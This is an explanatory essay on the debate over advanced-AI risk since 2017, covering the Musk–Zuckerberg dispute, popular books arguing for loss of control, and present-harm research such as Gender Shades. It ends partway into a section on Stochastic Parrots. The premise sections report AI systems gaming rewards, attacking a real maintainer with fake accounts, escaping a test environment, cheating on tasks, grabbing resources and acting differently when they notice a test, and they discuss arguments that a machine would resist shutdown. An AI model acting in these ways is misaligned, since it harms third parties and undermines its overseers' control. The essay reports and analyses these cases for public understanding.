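# The public and expert debate on advanced AI since 2017

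## The debate as it stood in 2017

Researchers, company heads, governments and the public have argued for years about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading and how it will affect people. Some fear that humans will lose control of machines smarter than they are. Others object to how existing systems already affect job applicants and criminal defendants, expect mass unemployment, or distrust the companies that build the technology. People already held all of these views by 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the subject to the attention of hundreds of millions of people. AI programs in 2017 could recognise faces, recommend posts or play board games, but each was good at only one thing.

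### The vocabulary

Much of the debate in 2017 was about machines that did not exist, and people used the terms for them loosely. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so a program that beats everyone at chess but cannot write a letter does not qualify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, require human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. An older definition, common in expert surveys, requires only that a system do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects these and stricter definitions and treats AGI as a family of concepts with no single threshold. Two forecasters who both predict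 "AGI by 2035" may therefore be predicting quite different machines.

*Superintelligence* is a stronger term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). A single system that could out-argue the best lawyer and out-design the best engineer would be approaching it.

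*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) described a small alignment failure. Researchers at OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015, trained a program to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game. The program won points while spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

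*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers they cannot reach. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

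*Large language models* hardly featured in the debate in 2017 but have since come to dominate it. A large language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it rates "Paris" as the likely continuation. *Generative AI* is the broader term for systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request.

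### How the long-term worry reached the public

The worry is much older than the technology that made it seem urgent. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

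Early predictions of human-level AI failed, and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many came to avoid discussing advanced future AI for fear of losing respectability.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, did a good deal to change that. It argues that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can serve any goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane goals. It also argues that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible has reason to turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and to prevent anyone from interfering.

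Bostrom argued that the obvious fix, asking for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, could still fail because the system could never be quite certain it had counted correctly. It would therefore have reason, he argued, to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

The argument depends on the assumption that such a system would act to maximise the expected value of something. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would. The paperclip story is best read as a demonstration that goals are hard to specify safely, not as an estimate of how likely such an outcome is.

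The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers in August 2014. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that month and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it. Baum attributes the burst of attention that followed mainly to the book, the celebrities and the campaigners who organised around them.

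The campaigners' first large success was an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), released that January by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers backed it at its release, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies such risks. Thousands more signed later. The letter was mildly worded, asking for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and the text itself doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

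The letter's mildness helps explain who signed it. Bostrom and Musk did, but so did Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. LeCun and Etzioni would soon be arguing against Musk. The letter is good evidence that by 2015 leading researchers thought the effects of AI on society were worth studying, but weak evidence that they shared Bostrom's fears.

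In January 2016 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, and even top researchers had expected machines to need another decade to win at it. According to Metz, LeCun had called such a program unlikely two weeks before the announcement. Within months AlphaGo also beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI saw its self-learning methods as a possible path to superintelligence. A sceptic could answer that AlphaGo played only Go. Its wins did show that well-informed people could be wrong by years about the timing of progress, at least for one game.

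### Musk and Zuckerberg

By 2017 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had been disagreeing in private about the dangers of AI for some time. In November 2014 Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner so that he, LeCun and others could talk Musk out of his fears, but they failed. In January 2017 Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence at the Asilomar conference in California, which also produced a set of principles for AI research. He told the audience that humanity was headed for "either superintelligence or civilization ending".

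The quarrel became public in July. At a meeting of US state governors on the 15th, Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs. The transcript published as e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* shows that Musk turned almost at once from jobs to the dangers of AI. He called it a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said governments should regulate it before the harm occurred.

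He gave two reasons. The first was that regulators normally act only after a string of accidents and a public outcry. He considered that tolerable with cars or faulty drugs, which hurt some people but don't threaten society as a whole. The second was that a company that slowed down alone would lose to its competitors, so only a regulator could slow them all.

Eight days later Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions in a live video. The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017) reports that one viewer mentioned Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He argued that panic so early in the technology's life could deprive people of benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to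 Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted again about his optimism. He did not name Musk, but mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read the mention of the award as a retort.

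The argument did not get far because Musk was talking about future machines and the danger of regulating too late, while Zuckerberg was talking about nearer ones and the harm of scaring people off. Both could have been right. Both also had a stake in AI, since Tesla's cars and Facebook's feeds depended on machine learning. A few weeks after the 2014 dinner, Musk had telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers to hire. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz that he thought both men's views were extreme.

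### Researchers who thought it too soon

Many people in the field sided with Zuckerberg, or at least against Musk. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) had collected several of their replies within days of Musk's speech to the governors, before Zuckerberg joined in. Etzioni described Musk's concern as a distraction from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. He concluded that it was "not a problem that needs immediate attention". Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, had earlier compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

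Critics had already disputed the argument that superintelligence could be ignored for now because it was far off. In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 responses, a response rate of 41 percent. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat.

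The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had picked "more than 25 years" in the survey but was still worried. The two also criticised the survey's design and found its results similar to those of an earlier survey that Bostrom had relied on. Etzioni apologised, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded.

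Russell and Dafoe had the better of that exchange. Asking people when advanced AI will arrive doesn't show how dangerous they think it will be, or how long preparation would take. Walsh's reasoning has a similar gap. He was calm partly because he expected the "healthy research community" already working on safeguards to finish in time. That is a reason for most people to leave the problem alone, but it also means somebody should be working on it.

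The sceptics' stronger objection was about method. At a conference in March 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Sam Harris, a writer who shared Musk's concern, "This is something you have made up". Brooks complained that no observation could prove Harris right or wrong. In 2017 that was largely true of superintelligence, but less true of the smaller failures, like the boat race, that Musk's side offered as early signs.

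### Three conversations

"The AI debate" was several debates, as Sandoval found when he asked Musk about jobs and got an answer about extinction. One debate, about superintelligence, drew on philosophy and physics as well as computer science. Another was about automation. Martin Ford, who had written a book on the threat of a jobless future, told Scharping that Musk's concerns were legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years away, and perhaps much further, whereas specialised AI could eliminate millions of jobs within two decades. Musk agreed that AI would disrupt employment, and told the governors that jobs in transport, which he put at about 12 percent of the total, would be among the first to go.

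A third conversation was about unfair or opaque algorithms already in use. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had written in the *New York Times* in 2016 that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence distracted from the discrimination that developers were building into everyday systems. One of her examples was software that US courts used to assess defendants, which journalists had found to be racially biased. Walsh partly shared this view and wanted governments to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", with its biased algorithms and demand for medical data. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, asked developers for transparency, accountability and traceability.

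Baum's paper, which first appeared online a month before the Musk–Zuckerberg quarrel, divided AI experts into "futurists" and "presentists", and counted both the people worried about jobs and those worried about bias as presentists. Two years later, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* still described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", though it argued that their subjects were closely connected.

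The best measurement covers a later period, 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. However, they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and by the same method about half of those with two or more papers had touched on both fields. Their data also leave out the economists who study jobs.

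The evidence for 2017 itself is more anecdotal, and it shows some overlap between the groups. Michael Osborne and Erik Brynjolfsson, both known for work on automation, had signed the 2015 letter, as had Bostrom. But people willing to sign the same general statement mostly went on to do different work for different audiences, and they often thought each other's subject took attention away from their own.

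### Attention, agreement and evidence

The participants in the debate were competing in large part for attention. Scholars of the news media use the term *agenda-setting* for influence over which questions people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Even readers who found Musk's warning to the governors absurd had spent time thinking about extinction rather than truck drivers' jobs.

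*Framing* is the choice of words or comparison that makes one aspect of an issue stand out. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics policy, found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built", a remark quoted in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*. Musk later scolded reporters for neglecting the deaths that self-driving technology in the same cars could prevent.

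*Salience* is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, which can differ a lot from how worried they say they are when asked. A voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her but not think of it when naming the country's biggest problems.

None of this shows how many people hold a view. Etzioni said in 2018 that concern about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suggests that he underestimated this concern, since nearly half of the researchers wanted more work on safety. It also notes that voiced opinion alone cannot distinguish "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". Only a survey that selects people regardless of how vocal they are can do that, and only for the question it asks.

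How widely a worry is publicized or shared does not show whether it is well founded. The bias Crawford wrote about was documented in records of real defendants and would have existed without any newspaper coverage. The case for fearing superintelligence rested in 2017 on an argument about goals and a few odd laboratory results. Musk's fame did not strengthen that case, and Etzioni's poll could not refute it.

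## The loss-of-control argument in popular books

Between 2017 and 2025 five books brought versions of Bostrom's argument to general readers: Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The authors disagree about how likely disaster is and what to do about it, but they share most of a line of reasoning:

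1. Machines can come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Ability does not bring good goals with it.
3. People do not know how to specify good goals exactly, or how to train them into a machine.
4. A capable machine with a wrong goal has reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching that goal.
5. People may therefore lose control of such a machine.

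The conclusion depends on all four premises, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at 41 percent. At 50 percent each, the figure is 6 percent. The premises aren't independent, since evidence that training goes wrong bears on several of them. Still, the arithmetic helps explain why sensible readers of the same books disagree so much.

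### What each book changed

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, presents advanced AI as a choice. The title *Life 3.0* refers to a scheme in which evolution fixes both the bodies and the behaviour of simple organisms (Life 1.0), humans can redesign their behaviour by learning (Life 2.0), and advanced AI could redesign both (Life 3.0). He describes twelve possible futures, including one in which everyone shares equally in the wealth that machines produce and another in which superintelligent machines keep a few people alive like animals in a zoo. He asks readers which future they would want instead of choosing one himself, and treats loss of control as one outcome among many. *Publishers Weekly* pointed out the awkwardness of calling for research on controlling superintelligent machines while admitting that control may be almost impossible.

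Russell, who had answered Etzioni in 2016, blamed the way his own field defines success. Researchers give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it meets that objective. Anything people value but forgot to include counts for nothing. He proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

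A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good can do best by leaving its owner in charge. In an invented example, a robot calculates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and shutting itself down is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6 if the owner approves good plans and stops bad ones, because a bad plan then counts as 0 instead of −10. But a robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by asking, and one whose owner judged badly might do better by not asking. Russell's design therefore depends on machines that don't become overconfident and on people whose behaviour is a decent guide to what they value.

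Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compared AI with other threats to humanity's future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, higher than his combined estimate for nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and all natural hazards. He also estimated that humanity spends less than 0.001 percent of gross world product specifically on reducing such risks. The one-in-ten figure is his personal judgement, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Unlike the paperclip story, it gave critics a definite claim to dispute.

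Christian, an American writer, began with failures that had already happened. Drawing on many interviews with researchers, he described court software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the kind of system Crawford had criticised in 2016, and programs that learn by collecting rewards. He treated both as cases of machines doing something their makers did not intend. This connected the long-term worry about losing control of AI with present harms, at a time when researchers on the two subjects mostly worked separately.

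Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They present this as a certainty, not just a possibility. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which repeats the passage in a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001. Both authors want every country to halt large-scale development of general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

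MIRI's certainty was deliberate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls once asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused.

### Premise 1: machines can exceed human ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered Russell's book in the *New York Times* in 2019. She doubted that a machine could have the breadth and flexibility of human thought without losing the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. The ethicist David Leslie, who reviewed the book in *Nature*, was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

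Large language models have since borne out part of Mitchell's objection. They are broad, but they lack precision and programmability. They state falsehoods fluently, and engineers cannot fix an error by correcting a line of code. Yet they remained fast, and their abilities kept growing, so the trade-off Mitchell described has done more to make machines hard to control than to keep them weak. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

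In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, part of an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that the worry is about future systems and that they know of no barrier in principle to building one smarter than people. They don't claim to know when it will happen. They also quote company heads who say openly that they are trying to build general intelligence or superintelligence. Those statements show that companies are attempting it, but little else.

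El Louadi (2025) attacked the argument more broadly in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025. According to El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, the argument requires sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and intractable. He says nobody had observed any of these in the sixty years since Good's paper.

He offers several kinds of evidence on self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it levelled off after a cycle or two. Human researchers devised every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. Performance rose smoothly as companies added computing power. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

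The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. Smooth curves from years when people did the research are also weak evidence of what happens once AI does much of it. By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the research. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, calls the assessment substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. He cites a calculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed-up had come some months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

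That is an extrapolation, and a speed-up could still level off before it became Good's runaway loop. But El Louadi's view that humans simply buy progress with more money was out of date within a year. The premise also doesn't depend on a runaway loop, because steady progress would take machines past human ability too, only later.

### Premise 2: ability does not bring good goals

Tegmark argues that the danger comes from competent machines whose goals differ from ours, not from malevolent ones. Russell gives the example of a geoengineering robot that takes the acid out of the oceans and asphyxiates humanity in the process.

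Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in such a robot. Mitchell argued more generally that common sense, values and social judgement are part of general intelligence, so a machine without them wouldn't be generally intelligent. This is the best objection to the premise, and it has some support from ordinary life, where people who are very bad at understanding others rarely achieve much.

The reply is that understanding a value differs from acting on it. A successful fraudster, for example, understands honesty well. This was mostly a point about words until a British government test in July 2026 provided some evidence for it. In the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures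 in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

The model could produce the social judgement on request but did not act on it. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the original test, and newer Claude models attacked less, though they also remarked more often that someone was testing them. One scenario can't settle how capable machines behave in general, but it counts against Mitchell's view that values come with competence.

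### Premise 3: people cannot reliably specify or instil good goals

Russell and Bostrom worried chiefly about specifying a goal completely, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about getting a goal into the machine at all. The latter two describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". A training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody chooses the individual numbers or can tell from them what goals the system has. When a chatbot threatened a *New York Times* reporter, and another called itself "MechaHitler", there was no line of code their developers could fix. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, without letting anyone choose the goals, and they think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values.

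Large language models are a problem for this premise because they learn from human writing. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, publicly suggested to Soares in March 2026 that such models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want. This objection is strong against the older worry about specification, since a chatbot asked to order paperclips can infer that the customer wants to stay alive without being given a list of every human value. It is much weaker against the worry about training, for the reason the British test illustrates.

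El Louadi objects on different grounds, regarding the known faults of language models as ordinary engineering problems. He says, without giving figures, that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude each year. He also sees sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, as excessive deference to people, which he considers the opposite of a machine coldly pursuing its own ends.

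Developers were trying to train honest assistants, and some of what they got was a habit of pleasing people. He is right that this flattery is not rebellion, but it is a mild example of the failure the premise describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much better case that training is imprecise than that this imprecision would kill everyone. Their argument requires that even a goal that is almost right become fatal once a system is strong enough. But flattery by a chatbot is only a nuisance, and an almost-right goal might be tolerable even in a powerful machine. Clara Collier, reviewing their book in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to the effective altruism movement, complained that they do not fully explain their premises.

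### Premise 4: a capable machine resists correction

The argument follows Bostrom's reasoning that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources. In 2025 a sceptic could answer that real systems behaved this way only in contrived experiments. El Louadi went further and called current models "devoid of the properties" that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible.

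Events in the summer of 2026 made that hard to maintain. *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, says that both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that models under test had hacked other organisations. OpenAI had meant to test one model without internet access, but the model exploited an unknown security flaw and reportedly escaped its test environment. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describing groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and investigated "their own mortality". They are defending a thesis, and they selected the most alarming details.

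Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had been told the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

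The incidents are good evidence that, when it helps with a task, AI agents will acquire access their developers meant to deny them, which is half of what Bostrom predicted. They are weaker evidence that agents will defend their goals against the people in charge, because an agent can break out to finish a task without resisting correction. El Louadi's "none observed" is therefore wrong about worrying autonomous behaviour, unless "strategic awareness" means something close to a settled plan against humanity.

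No one has observed his third phenomenon, lethal and intractable misalignment, but if it had happened, no one would be alive to write papers about it. El Louadi argues that sixty years without an observation should make people more sceptical, but that depends on when such misalignment should have been expected to appear. For most of those years no machine could hold a conversation, let alone break into a company's computers, so their harmlessness is almost no evidence about machines that can do both.

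### The conclusion: people may lose control

Some critics accept all four premises but reject the conclusion. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, always assumed that machines could outdo people. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the extinction itself. Kaveh also argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a coordinated worldwide attack would be hard to prepare in secret.

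Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy to chess. An ordinary player facing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can't predict its moves but can safely predict the result. Kaveh answers that the physical world is not a chessboard. He seems right, at least as an argument against certainty and early dates. In chess, both sides see everything and moves take effect instantly, whereas building a factory takes trucks, permits and months of work. Steven Levy of *Wired* also doubted the scenarios, which instinctively struck him as too bizarre to be true, but he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

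None of this refutes the weaker conclusion that people could lose control of AI, suddenly or through growing dependence, without a robot army or a quick ending. An estimate like Ord's one in ten, which is higher than many AI researchers give when surveyed, is compatible with much of Kaveh's scepticism, but the claim in the 2025 book's title is not.

### Sales and reviews

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the *New York Times* general bestseller list in 2017. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number 7 on the newspaper's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 in hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader there wondered what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. The doubt was fair, because a weekly list measures concentrated buying, and MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone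 Dies” release day!* (2025) urged supporters to buy in the first week because pre-orders would count along with that week's sales. MIRI says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in. The institute treated it as a campaign and never expected to make money.

Reviewers were kinder to the earlier, milder books. Ian Sample of *The Guardian* called *Human Compatible* the most important book on AI of 2019, and the *New York Times* put *The Alignment Problem* first in a 2024 list of the five best books on the subject. Reviewers split over the 2025 book. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that its authors were earnest and not grifters, but "just wrong", because they had not made a scientific case based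 on evidence. Even a furious review in a national magazine partly served the book's aim of raising an alarm, since it described the argument to people who would never have read the book.

### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares tried to measure whether such a book changes minds by surveying one audience. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at a Harvard book event. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after, estimating how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

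About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which doesn't necessarily mean a rise of 20 points.

Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
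| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. The pattern among the rest is clearer. All the groups started from similar estimates, so that pattern wasn't simply a result of newcomers having more room to rise.

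The study is decent evidence that an hour with Soares changed what some attendees wrote down immediately afterwards. It provides little evidence about the public, because the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived already thinking disaster about as likely as not. Half the audience is missing from the results. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the argument from the pressure to agree with a speaker who has just made it. Nobody asked the attendees again a month later. The two people who ran the event also wrote the paper, though they acknowledge most of these limits.

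### Politicians and executives

Prominent people recommended these books from the start. Musk called *Life 3.0* worth reading, and Barack Obama put it on his reading list for 2018. In 2021 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, named *The Alignment Problem* among five books that had inspired him. Four years later Microsoft was still pursuing scale. According to Soares and Yudkowsky, it was one of three companies that each planned to spend between $75 billion and $100 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

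The 2025 book had a more political reception. Its admirers included the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former central banker Ben Bernanke. While asking for donations, MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it did not name them. The best public example is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who held up the book at a hearing in January 2026 and recommended it.

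That June, Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop "self-preservation" or set their own goals. A companion amendment from Sherman listed "shutdown avoidance" among the warning signs. Both amendments follow Bostrom's reasoning. But Sherman had given a speech about such dangers in 2007, so the book can't have convinced him of them, though it gave him something to point to.

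Congress had heard about the problem before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes an earlier House hearing at which a witness warned that any nation developing superintelligence could lose control of it.

The much larger wave of alarm in 2026 followed events at AI companies. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders sent the heads of AI companies a letter telling them to "Stop building machines that humans cannot control". The letter, quoted by Obeidallah (2026) in *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity, you must read*, cited almost daily news stories about companies losing control. In September, a researcher announced their resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the resignation brought extinction to "the center of conversation". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped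 by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also linked the mood on Capitol Hill to warnings from Anthropic insiders.

In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Cirrone (2026) reported that Tegmark, who had published *Life 3.0* nine years earlier, was in Washington that month. He was calling for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the one that approves American medicines.

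## Present harms against future catastrophe

While Tegmark, Russell and Ord were writing about machines that did not yet exist, other researchers were studying the harms of existing ones. They wrote about software that worked worse for some groups, and cameras and databases that tracked people without their consent. They also wrote about the badly paid workers who label data and screen out violent text, and the few companies that own most of the computing power. By 2023 many of them saw talk of extinction as part of the problem.

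### Gender Shades

In 2017, commercial software could label a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft examined whether it did so equally well for everyone. Two leading collections of test photographs were of little use because 80 and 86 percent of the people in them had lighter skin, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

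They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products made these shares of mistakes:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

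Darker-skinned women made up a fifth of the sample but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the products' mistakes. A company could have hidden this disparity by reporting only its product's average accuracy, which was about 90 percent. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the disparity, the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. In that group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

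The study did not establish why the products failed. Skin colour itself may matter less than facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training photographs. Journalists often misdescribed the study as a test of facial recognition, which matches a face to a name. Buolamwini and Gebru did cite other research on police use of facial recognition, which found that American police databases covered at least 117 million people and that officers were more likely to run searches on African Americans. Their own results show directly that the products performed unequally, but are only indirect evidence about wrongful arrests.

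All three companies released new versions within a year, and a 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that these made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Nobody working on superintelligence could point to a similar case, in which a fault had been measured and outsiders could check the repair.

### Stochastic Parrots

In 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* extended this kind of criticism to large language models. The paper, by the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender with Gebru and colleagues, is about whether language models can be too big. Its argument has four steps.

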